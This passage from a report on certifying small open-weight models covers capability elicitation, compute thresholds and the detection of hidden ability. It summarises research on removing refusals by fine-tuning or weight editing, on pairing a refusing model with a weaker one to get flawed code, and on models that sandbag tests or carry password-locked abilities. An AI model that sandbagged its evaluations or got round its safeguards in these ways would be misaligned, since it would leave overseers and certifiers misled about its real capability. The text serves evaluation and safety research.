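Only the file sizes are hard limits. The figures in the last two columns are extrapolated from experiments on much smaller models, and a better training method might let a model store more. They are still useful for judging claims about how broad a model's knowledge is. A 4-billion-parameter model cannot contain a 20-gigabyte archive of random-looking data, such as encryption keys, and it is very unlikely to store most of the facts that a much larger model does.

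Dangerous knowledge doesn't need much space. A 500-page textbook with 2,000 characters per page is about 1 megabyte of uncompressed text, so 1 gigabyte can hold about a thousand of them. A phone-sized model trained mainly on computer security could contain detailed knowledge of that subject and little else. Size limits the total amount of knowledge a model can store, whatever the subject. A poor score on AA-Omniscience, which covers many subjects, is therefore weak evidence about whether a model's knowledge includes a particular method of attack.

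### Longer reasoning and outside information

A model can work out answers that it is too small to store. A chess program of a few megabytes can beat any human player if it has time to search through possible moves, although no file of that size could list the best move in every position. A small language model can also make up for its size by writing out more reasoning, or by trying several answers and choosing the best.

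Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They tested a small model on competition mathematics problems and let it use extra computation either to revise its answers one after another or to produce many solutions while a second model, trained to judge each step, guided the search. On problems that the small model sometimes solved unaided, extra computation could make it better than a model about 14 times larger that used the same total computation. On the hardest problems, it helped very little, and the computation was better used on a larger model.

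Those results come from an older model. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) went further in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, where a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a standard set of mathematics problems. The 1 billion figure doesn't include the separate reward model that the method uses to score steps in the solutions. The reward models tested had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Mathematics also suits this method because judging a solution is often easier than finding one. The same is true of some hacking tasks, since an attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works, but it is mostly not true of planning a secret operation.

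Current small models have learned to reason at length on their own, without a separate judge. Artificial Analysis ran Qwen3.8 27B at four levels of reasoning effort on the latest index, using the same weights each time:

| Reasoning effort | Index score | Text generated (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 37.5 |
| Low | 16 | 77.3 |
| Medium | 18 | 89.3 |
| Highest | 20 | 128 |

On the latest version of the benchmark, the model's score doubles between no reasoning and the highest reasoning effort, while the amount of text rises to about 3.4 times its starting level. On version 4.1.1, according to Qubrid, the same model scored 35 with no reasoning, 44 at medium effort and 52 at the highest. A certifier who tested it with reasoning switched off would have seen about half of its top score on the latest version and two thirds on version 4.1.1. Longer reasoning mainly takes a home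 user more time. In October, Artificial Analysis reported that a laptop with an NVIDIA chip finished a set of agentic tasks with this model in 18.7 minutes.

Some designs do more computation with each weight without producing longer answers. In November 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a "looped" model, which passes its input through the same layers more than once. Artificial Analysis gives it a score of 20 and finds that few models score as high with so few parameters in use at a time.

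Reasoning cannot recover a fact that the model never stored and cannot derive, but the user can supply it. Artificial Analysis allows no tools in AA-Omniscience, so the model has to answer from memory, but people who run a model at home can give it tools. Qwen3.8 27B can read about 384 pages at once, enough for most of a textbook, and it scores 82% on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. It does much worse on harder tests of the same kind. It succeeds 16.4% of the time on GDP.pdf, where an answer about professional documents must satisfy every criterion on a list.

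So poor recall should reassure a certifier only if the claim excludes the use of documents and web search. The claim about Model M allows web search. Excluding it would make the claim easier to support but much less useful.

### More capability from the same number of parameters

Even an accurate rule about what models of a given size can do goes out of date quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly. They first trained a series of reference models and worked out how performance rises with size. For any other model, they then asked how many parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well. They call this number the effective size, $N_{\text{eff}}$, and divide it by the actual size $N$ to get the model's capability density:

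$$\rho = \frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N}$$

If a 4-billion-parameter model performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would, its density is 3. Xiao and colleagues found that the highest density among open models doubled roughly every three months (three and a half in a later version of their paper). At the slower rate, density grows almost elevenfold in a year ($2^{12/3.5} \approx 10.8$), so performance that takes 27 billion parameters today would take about 2.5 billion a year from now.

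This trend is based on benchmark scores, so density will rise faster than real ability if developers increasingly train small models for the tests. The trend also describes the best model available at each date, and most models are worse. It cannot continue indefinitely for factual recall, because there is a limit to how many facts a model can store in a given number of parameters. No comparable limit is known for how efficiently a model can reason. If both findings hold, small models should keep catching up on reasoning while remaining poor at recall, which is roughly what Artificial Analysis found in April.

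The trend affects general rules more than individual certificates. Model M will not become more capable on its own, though someone may fine-tune it with better data. But a regulator that exempted every model below 5 billion parameters because none could do a certain task today might be exempting models that can do it within a year.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have generally used training compute instead of size. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

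California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including any later fine-tuning, and places its strictest duties on developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A 2023 US executive order also used $10^{26}$, but set a threshold of $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a specialised model might be dangerous at a much smaller scale. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

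A common approximation shows where small models fall. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of training text:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Training on that many tokens takes about $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations for a 4-billion-parameter model and about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ for a 27-billion-parameter model. Both totals fall between the two European thresholds. The larger model would need more than 600 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

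Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for each token. Qwen3.5 35B A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token, and $N$ in the formula is the smaller number. On the same text, it takes about a ninth of the computation of Qwen3.5 27B, which uses all its weights. Yet it scored 37 on the April index, only 5 points lower. The limit on stored information, however, depends on all 35 billion parameters.

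Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. More compute generally goes with more capability, and more capability with more risk. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, and outsiders can check it to some extent. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold also wouldn't affect small companies and most academic researchers. They recommend using compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve closer examination, but don't think it should determine on its own what protections a model needs.

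Hooker is much more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, distillation, tools and longer reasoning can make a model more capable with little or no extra training compute. She also gives many examples of smaller models outperforming larger ones. A fixed compute threshold is likely to miss risky models later, so she suggests thresholds that are updated as the field changes and a risk index that combines compute with other measures.

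Epoch AI's data show that the relationship between training compute and capability is changing. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, and gives the original March 2023 version a capability score of 126. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations and scores 148. The European presumption of systemic risk, which applies above $10^{25}$ operations, therefore covers GPT-4 but not the much stronger Kimi K2.5. Grok 4, from July 2025, scores 147 with roughly 86 times the compute of Kimi K2.5, although Epoch calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative. Kimi K2.5 is far too large for a home computer, but developers of small models can use the same efficiency gains.

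Distillation makes training compute a less reliable guide to capability, especially for small models. The AI Act's recitals count the computation a developer spends on generating synthetic training data and on fine-tuning, but they don't mention the computation used to train the stronger model that produced the data. A small model can thus benefit from a very large training run while its own total stays low.

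The European law has a partial remedy, because the Commission can designate a model below the $10^{25}$ threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission would first need evidence about what the model can do.

Heim and Koessler's argument still works as a way for regulators to prioritise models. New abilities tend to appear first in models trained with a great deal of compute, so a regulator with few staff should look there first. The threshold then gives some advance notice of what small models will do, but the notice is short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that frontier abilities will probably be widely available without restrictions in less than a year. A certificate instead concerns whether a particular file has an ability, whichever model had it first.

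### What this leaves for Model M

Suppose the developer of Model M trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute would fall below the thresholds for systemic risk in Europe and for frontier models in California, but neither this nor its small size is evidence that it solves fewer than one practitioner-level task in twenty. The 4-bit file has ample room for the text of several shelves of security textbooks, and the user can search the web for anything missing.

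Model size and training compute can still help the certifier plan the testing. Models of about the same size and compute show what Model M might be able to do, but they must be recent, because the best models of a year ago are a poor guide. If one of them, with good tools and fine-tuning, solves practitioner-level tasks, the certifier should expect the claim to fail and test Model M in the same way first. If they all fail those tasks by a wide margin, the certifier has a modest reason to expect that Model M will too.

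Comparison with larger models is stronger evidence when the model being certified is much smaller. If no model with 27 billion parameters can do a task after serious elicitation, a general-purpose model with 1 billion parameters, trained in a similar way on less compute, probably can't either. The certifier might then run fewer tests, provided the developer discloses the training data and it contains no concentration of security material or outputs from a stronger model. Without that information, the certifier cannot distinguish a weak generalist from a specialist of the same size, and should run the full tests.

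## Bringing out the most a model can do

Suppose Model M solves none of the certifier's tasks on the first run. The claim must still hold when users write better prompts, add tools, let the model reason for longer and train it further, so the certifier has to try all of these. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a statement about capability that doesn't describe this effort "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

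It makes sense to start with the methods that take the fewest resources. If one of them takes Model M well above the 5% limit, the claim is false and the certifier can stop. The certifier needs the more demanding methods only if the model keeps scoring low. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats even adversarial fine-tuning, one of the most resource-intensive methods, as a necessary step before releasing open weights.

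### What elicitation gained in the past

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares the gains from different methods by estimating how much more training compute would have improved a model by the same amount. If a model with a web browser does as well as one trained with five times the compute and no browser, the browser's "compute-equivalent gain" is 5. Most of the methods surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

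| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Training the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
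| Agent software that splits a task among copies of the model | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Generating 100 solutions and letting a trained checker choose | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

The tool-use result came from a 6.7-billion-parameter model, which would count as small today. With tools, it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on those questions.

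Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers and don't have high confidence in any single figure. They found that many methods worked only on large enough models. Since then, developers have built some of the methods into their models. Current small models reason step by step without being prompted to, so a certifier who prompts them to do so should expect to gain much less than a factor of 9.

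### Prompts, tools and agent software

Improving the prompt takes a few days of a tester's time and very little computing. The tester reads the failed attempts, looks for misunderstood instructions or answers in the wrong format, and rewrites the prompt. Testers should ideally do this on practice tasks of the same difficulty, so that the secret tasks stay unused until the final test. It is reasonable to stop when several testers, working separately, can no longer raise the practice score by rewording the prompt.

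Agent software takes more work and can make a much larger difference. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five hosted models on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. Each model used three kinds of agent software in turn: a simple loop that alternates between thinking and acting, a version with separate planner, actor and rater roles, and one that writes a full plan before carrying it out.

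The choice of program changed accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest-tier of the three Anthropic models, the difference was 23 points on the easier tasks and 20 on the harder ones. No program was best for every model. On the harder tasks, the program with three roles beat the simple loop for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's.

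Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their software, but the results did not support this. Some of the difference may come from the simple loop's slightly different set of tools. Starace is also a single independent researcher who tested no open-weight models and left reasoning modes off. Even so, a certifier who tries only one program could easily underestimate a model by 20 points, which is four times the limit in Model M's claim.

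Bringing out the most a model can do mainly takes skilled labour. Starace reports that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning agent software for two models. A user with four weeks could do similar tuning, or could download agent software that others have spent months improving. The certifier should therefore start with several publicly available agent programs and improve the best one.

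Failed attempts help show when to stop improving the software around a model. If Model M often runs out of time, loses track of its notes or mistypes commands, better software might still help. Further work on the software is less likely to help if the model uses its tools well but repeatedly makes mistakes about how the target works.

### Longer reasoning

Qwen3.8 27B's index score was twice as high at its highest reasoning setting as with no reasoning. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how far such gains go. It gave frontier models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, counting everything the model read and wrote. When the model's working text grew too long, the model replaced older parts with a summary and continued.

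The gains varied widely by benchmark. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the number of tokens from 1 million to 10 million raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test that people already run with about 16 million tokens, increasing the number to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

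Feedback also raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Models gained 25 points from submitting new answers when they were told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they weren't. Attackers can often see whether an exploit worked, so a test of Model M should let it run its exploits and see the results.

Such large budgets are affordable on a small model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so 50 million tokens on Model M take about $2.7 \times 10^{18}$ operations. If a rented graphics processor performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second and costs $2.50 an hour, the attempt would take just under two hours and cost about $5. Real costs may be several times higher, because processors are rarely this busy. But a user with $1,000 could still pay for ten such attempts at a task, so the certifier has no good reason to test with a smaller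 budget.

McFadyen and colleagues also define when a curve has become nearly flat, which can serve as a stopping rule. If $y(T)$ is the percentage of tasks solved with a budget of $T$ tokens, they estimate the remaining growth as

$$g = \frac{y(T) - y(T/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Let $g$ be the expected increase in the percentage of tasks solved if the token budget were ten times larger and the current trend continued. Growth is considered weak when $g$ is below 1 percentage point. If a model solved 1.0% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 1.2% with 50 million, $g$ would be about 0.7, and the certifier could stop raising the budget.

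A flat curve can also come from the test setup, such as a time limit or poor summaries, so the certifier should check that the curve stays flat with different agent software. McFadyen and colleagues tested only frontier models, but one of their results resembles what a small model's certifier hopes to find. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve flattened, apparently because the remaining steps were beyond the model.

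### Fine-tuning and the safety gap

A user can fine-tune a model to stop it refusing or to make it better at a task. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of removing refusals. Their free software removes a model's safeguards and tests the model before and after. They tried it on Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion.

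The toolkit measures knowledge and willingness separately. It tests knowledge with WMDP, nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are harmless themselves but cover subjects close to dangerous knowledge. It measures willingness by how often the model complies with openly harmful requests. Multiplying the two scores gives a stand-in for danger that Dombrowski and colleagues call "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference between this score before and after removing the safeguards.

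The table gives their biology results for one removal method, which edits the weights without further training. The danger scores are products of their rounded published figures.

| Model | Knowledge (before → after) | Compliance (before → after) | Danger score (before → after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% → 56% | 2% → 67% | 0.01 → 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% → 66% | 3% → 85% | 0.02 → 0.56 |
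| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% → 74% | 0% → 98% | 0.00 → 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 99% | 0.15 → 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67% → 65% | 75% → 92% | 0.50 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% → 74% | 43% → 99% | 0.32 → 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81% → 81% | 20% → 100% | 0.16 → 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 98% | 0.18 → 0.82 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens with model size. In both families, the danger score after the safeguards are removed rises with size. But with this method, the gap among the Llama models is largest at 8 billion parameters, because the 70-billion-parameter model complied with 18% of the harmful requests even before removal.

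For a certificate, the score after removal matters more than the gap, because a model can have a small gap and still be unsafe. Qwen2.5 1.5B has a gap of only 0.10 because it refused so little before removal.

Knowledge scores hardly changed, so removing safeguards revealed what the models already knew without adding to it. When fine-tuning was used instead of direct editing, only 51 harmful examples were needed to raise the compliance of Llama 3.1 8B from 0% to 73%, and 50 examples with harmless answers had a similar effect. But fine-tuning on the harmful examples also lowered the quality of the model's answers to ordinary trivia from 93% to 70%, while direct editing left it at 92%. A certifier who removes refusals carelessly may damage the model and then mistake the damage for a lack of ability.

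The danger score is a rough measure. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it is too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. The WMDP questions have four possible answers, so a model that always complied but guessed every answer would still score about 0.25. The score can also be too low, because it doesn't test what models can do with tools or on long tasks. Qwen2.5 32B answers 61% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, but this is weak evidence of whether it could break into a computer.

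Fine-tuning for skill costs more, though it is still cheap on a small model. At the rental price assumed above, $1,000 buys 400 hours and about $5.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations. This is 0.01% of Model M's original training, at the low end of the fine-tuning costs that Davidson and colleagues found, and enough to train Model M on about 3.6 billion tokens, or roughly 14,000 textbooks of 500 pages. Few users have that much good material on hacking, so they are more likely to run short of useful examples than of computing. The certifier can stop when doubling the number of examples no longer improves results on tasks outside the training set.

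### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Reinforcement learning needs tasks whose answers a computer can check, but not worked solutions. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to success more likely. This takes far more computing than fine-tuning on examples because the model must generate every attempt.

OpenAI used this method in its worst-case study of gpt-oss-120b. It assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used the training software it uses for its own reasoning models.

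OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on general tests such as GPQA held up. OpenAI then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. It did not train one for AI self-improvement, its third risk category, because it considered the model far from the High threshold there.

**Biology.** To count as High, a model must give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. Besides web browsing, the training covered public biology question sets, material developed with specialists, and laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. OpenAI added the protocols because early versions trailed human experts most at finding such errors.

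**Cybersecurity.** OpenAI trained the model on 264 high-school, university and uncategorised capture-the-flag challenges. The model had a command line, security tools and web access, but OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions. OpenAI kept the professional challenges for the final test and used a separate benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training.

The main comparisons came out as follows:

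| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge in biology | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
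| Four outside biology tests by SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Five simulated computer networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

Training improved the biology results substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. On the long-answer test, the released model scored 0% because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. Letting many copies of the model vote on an answer did not improve the results further.

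In cybersecurity, training helped so little that the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI also tried training on a stronger model's successful attempts and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. Neither added more than four percentage points. The original model never refused these tasks, so training could not improve its results by removing refusals. OpenAI had also already trained it extensively to use tools, which may have left less for further training to add. A small model whose developer skipped this training could gain much more.

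OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

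The cybersecurity result looks stronger than the biology one. The model solved none of the five simulated networks without hints, though OpenAI rated four of them easy. In biology, fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on the outside tests, so the conclusion that it was below High depends on how far below High o3 was. OpenAI does not quantify that gap, and it was already treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

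OpenAI acknowledges that it may not have brought out everything gpt-oss could do. Its training sets were fairly small, and none of the hacking tasks involved previously unknown flaws in real software. The agent software was also simple, and most failures on the hacking tasks came from general problems that better software might reduce, such as wasting time, mishandling tools or giving up too early. OpenAI also didn't try adding back the dangerous biology texts it had filtered out of the original training data.

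The comparison with other open-weight models has a different bias because OpenAI did not fine-tune those models. The results therefore probably overstate how much capability gpt-oss added beyond the models people could already download. This strengthens the case for release on grounds of marginal risk.

OpenAI ran this training only on the 120-billion-parameter model. It left out gpt-oss-20b, which is in the small-model range, because that model is less capable. This shortcut is sensible when the same developer trained both models in similar ways. A certifier of Model M could use it only if the developer also had a larger model that had failed the same tests. OpenAI warns that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach High.

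### Models used in combination

A model that fails alone may succeed with help from another model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this with models that are now old. The task was to write working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, a frontier model at the time, could write good programs but almost always refused to add the flaw. The weaker open-weight models would usually comply, but many of them couldn't write the program.

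So the researchers asked Claude for a secure program and had a weaker model insert the flaw. Each request to Claude was harmless, so there was nothing for it to refuse. Success rates on 300 tasks were:

| Weaker model | Best result alone | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

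Claude 3 Opus scored 0% alone. GPT-4's only role was to judge whether each program worked and contained the flaw. The exact figures may therefore be off, but judging errors can't easily explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

A model's low score on its own was a poor guide to what it could contribute. The three Llama models all scored between 0% and 3% alone, but their combined results ranged from 4% to 43%, and the smallest did better than the middle one. A certifier who saw only the scores the models got alone might have given all three the same certificate.

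In another experiment, the weaker model also did the planning. It generated harmless tasks related to the harmful one, sent them to the frontier model, and used the answers as examples. A person with little skill could therefore automate the whole process.

Model M's claim covers only attempts made without help from another AI model, so a success with such help would not refute it. But anyone who downloads Model M can also subscribe to a frontier model. A certifier could separately test Model M working with a hosted assistant that refuses harmful requests. Repeating the test with an older small model in place of Model M would show how much Model M contributes. If the results are about the same, the danger comes mostly from the assistant and from small models that people already have. This result belongs alongside the certificate, not as part of it, because it will change when better assistants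 become available.

### Can tests give an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart would object that none of these methods can establish a limit, since testers cannot tell whether they have reached a model's best performance. They add that a model may be partly competent at several skills that a dangerous task requires, and might learn the missing parts from the right material in its prompt. It could then succeed at the whole task even though it narrowly fails a test of each skill.

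They are less pessimistic about misuse, because a human attacker benefits only from abilities that people can bring out, whereas a model acting on its own might use abilities that no tester has found. They think testers can probably outperform amateurs, though perhaps not governments.

The usual reply is to give testers an advantage over users and then add a safety margin. Open weights take away one advantage, exclusive access to the model, but a certifier can still employ experts, spend $100,000 where the user in the claim has $1,000, and ask the developer for its training software and data. OpenAI had this kind of advantage over most people who would download gpt-oss. Such an advantage is easier to obtain with a small model because each experiment costs less.

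This reply works only for a claim that names a user, because nobody can have an advantage over every future user. Even a named user can benefit from experts, since one of them may publish an improved copy of the model for anyone to download.

Barnett and Thiergart also suggest that skilled attackers may not bother to bring out the abilities of a model less capable than they are. They make an exception for models that allow attacks on a much larger scale. Small models may fall under this exception, since they are cheap to run in large numbers.

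The margin has to allow for methods the testers did not think of. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which protections begin at a level of capability below the one known to be dangerous. Testers could use their compute-equivalent gains to choose its size. Suppose the developer of Model M has a larger model, trained in the same way with 20 times the compute, that also fails the tasks with good tools. A new method with a gain of 20 would then probably not bring Model M up to the threshold. However, some methods had gains above 20, and users can combine several. Few developers will have trained a larger model that is still this weak, so most will have to rely on Model M's failure at easier tasks.

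A margin is easiest to show for a weak model. *Safety Cases* rates inability arguments as potentially strong, but rates their ability to keep working for more advanced systems as weak. A system that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities that an inability argument has to rule out.

The harder problem is knowing when to stop testing. A flat performance curve shows only that one method has stopped helping, and another method may raise performance again. Testers can also run out of budget before the curve flattens, since ten models were still improving after 50 million tokens. With more money, testers can search for longer, but they still won't know how much capability they have missed.

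Developers of hosted models can tolerate this uncertainty more easily. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind plans to use tests for dangerous capabilities to decide when a model needs restrictions on its use and protection against theft of its weights. If the tests miss something, the developer can still add restrictions later. This isn't possible once the weights are public, so stopping the tests too early is a more serious mistake for open models.

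Barnett and Thiergart are therefore right that tests cannot set a limit on what a model could ever do. Their argument is weaker against a claim about what a particular user can achieve with stated resources before a stated date. Tests can support that claim if the testers clearly had more resources than the user, their last efforts gained little, and the model also failed easier tasks. Even then, the claim depends on a judgement about methods that nobody has tried. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that an inability argument could in theory rest on understanding how the system works instead of on capability tests.

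### When to stop testing Model M

The certifier should set the stopping rules before testing begins, because it may be tempted to stop as soon as the results look good. For Model M, the rules might require experienced security specialists to spend at least three months and $50,000, using every method that the claim allows. The specialists would also have to try reinforcement learning, which might be too expensive for the user but could reveal abilities that cheaper methods would also bring out.

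Suppose Model M solves 2% of the practice tasks with the help of prompts and agent software, counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. Longer reasoning raises this to 2.5%, and adding both kinds of training raises it to 2.7%. The gains are shrinking, and 2.7% is well below the 5% limit even though the testers spent 50 times what the user can. If Model M also fails most apprentice-level tasks, the certifier has good reason to move on to the final test, which uses the secret tasks.

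Now suppose the figures are 1%, 2% and 4.5%. The last figure is still below the 5% limit, but training more than doubled the score, and more training might take it past the limit. The certifier should keep going or refuse the certificate. Even if a user with $1,000 could not get that far today, someone may find a cheaper way to do it within the six months that the claim covers.

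## Checking for ability that the test did not show

Suppose Model M scores 2.7% on the practice tasks after three months of elicitation. The certifier still has to check whether the score understates what the model can do. A low score could help this developer publish the weights, contest the European presumption of systemic risk, or sell to companies that want light security controls, although developers usually want high scores because they attract users.

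Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led from the UK AI Security Institute, mention three ways in which a model could come to score below its ability:

- The developer trains it to score low. The certifier then faces an opponent who may know how certifiers work.
- The model holds back by itself, for instance to avoid showing a dangerous ability.
- The developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppresses it. The developer may sincerely believe that the knowledge is gone, yet a user can bring it back.

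*Neural Thickets* (2026) notes that researchers generally associate sandbagging with larger models, so the first and third cases are probably more pressing for a small model. The second is still worth checking for, and *Propensities Please* (2026) describes one way to do it. The researchers train a model to believe that a harmless data-analysis test measures a dangerous ability, then check whether its score drops. A drop would show that the model tends to hold back, but not that it did so on any particular test. Measuring that directly would require knowing what the model can really do.

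### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers need models with known hidden abilities to test whether a detection method works. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) provides them. A password-locked model performs badly unless the prompt contains a certain password, so researchers can measure its hidden ability by supplying the password. Fine-tuning on good worked solutions restored nearly all of the hidden ability, while poorer solutions restored less. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights and someone who can solve the tasks.

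Tice and colleagues (2024) tried a method that needs the weights but no solutions. They added random noise to the weights, which normally makes a model worse. If a model is performing below its ability, however, the noise can disrupt whatever lowers its score, so the score goes up. They reported that such a rise reliably indicated sandbagging across several models and tests, but later studies have been less encouraging.

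### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

Taylor and colleagues tested these and other methods in a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models. Two hid an ability that a password would unlock, and the other three were harmless. The red team also gave three of the five odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to tempt the other team into false accusations.

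The blue team had to work out which models were holding back, and on which of five tests: general reasoning, coding, capture-the-flag hacking, GPQA Diamond and tic-tac-toe. It could compare the models with one it knew to be honest, Llama 3.1 8B. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, change the prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to sixteen worked solutions per test.

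| Model | What it was | Blue team's suspicion, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama 3.3 70B, hiding ability on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Llama 3.3 70B, hiding ability only at hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Mistral Large, harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Devstral Small, harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. To win, it had to put the probability that a model was hiding something at 90% or more for each model that was, and at 50% or less for each harmless one. Taylor and colleagues think this rule pushed the team's estimates to extremes. But the team was badly wrong about Cedar. After the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was the only model it would confidently release.

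Yew was a copy of the honest comparison model, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that size, so it mistook ordinary weakness, such as repeating commands that had already failed, for concealment. A certifier who assumes that a 27-billion-parameter model must be good at hacking could make the same mistake.

The methods compare as follows. The last two come from experiments after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were hiding ability.

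| Method | Access needed | Models hiding ability | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the answers | Answers only | Found nothing in Cedar, some signs in Oak | Frequent false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Permission to run the model | Oak gained 8 points at hacking; Cedar gained less than some harmless models | Often improved as much or more |
| Deception probes | Internal activity | Clear signal in Cedar, none in Oak | False alarms |
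| Training on one solved task from the same test | Weights and a solution | Restored the hidden ability in both | Some gains of about 10 points |
| Training on a solved task from another test | Weights and a solution | Worked on Cedar, failed on Oak | Some gains of about 10 points |
| Training the model not to refuse | Weights and suitable examples | No gain | No gain |
| Adding noise | Weights | Small, inconsistent gains | No clear separation |
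| Sparse autoencoders | Weights and a separately trained analysis tool | Some suspicious features | False alarms seemed possible |

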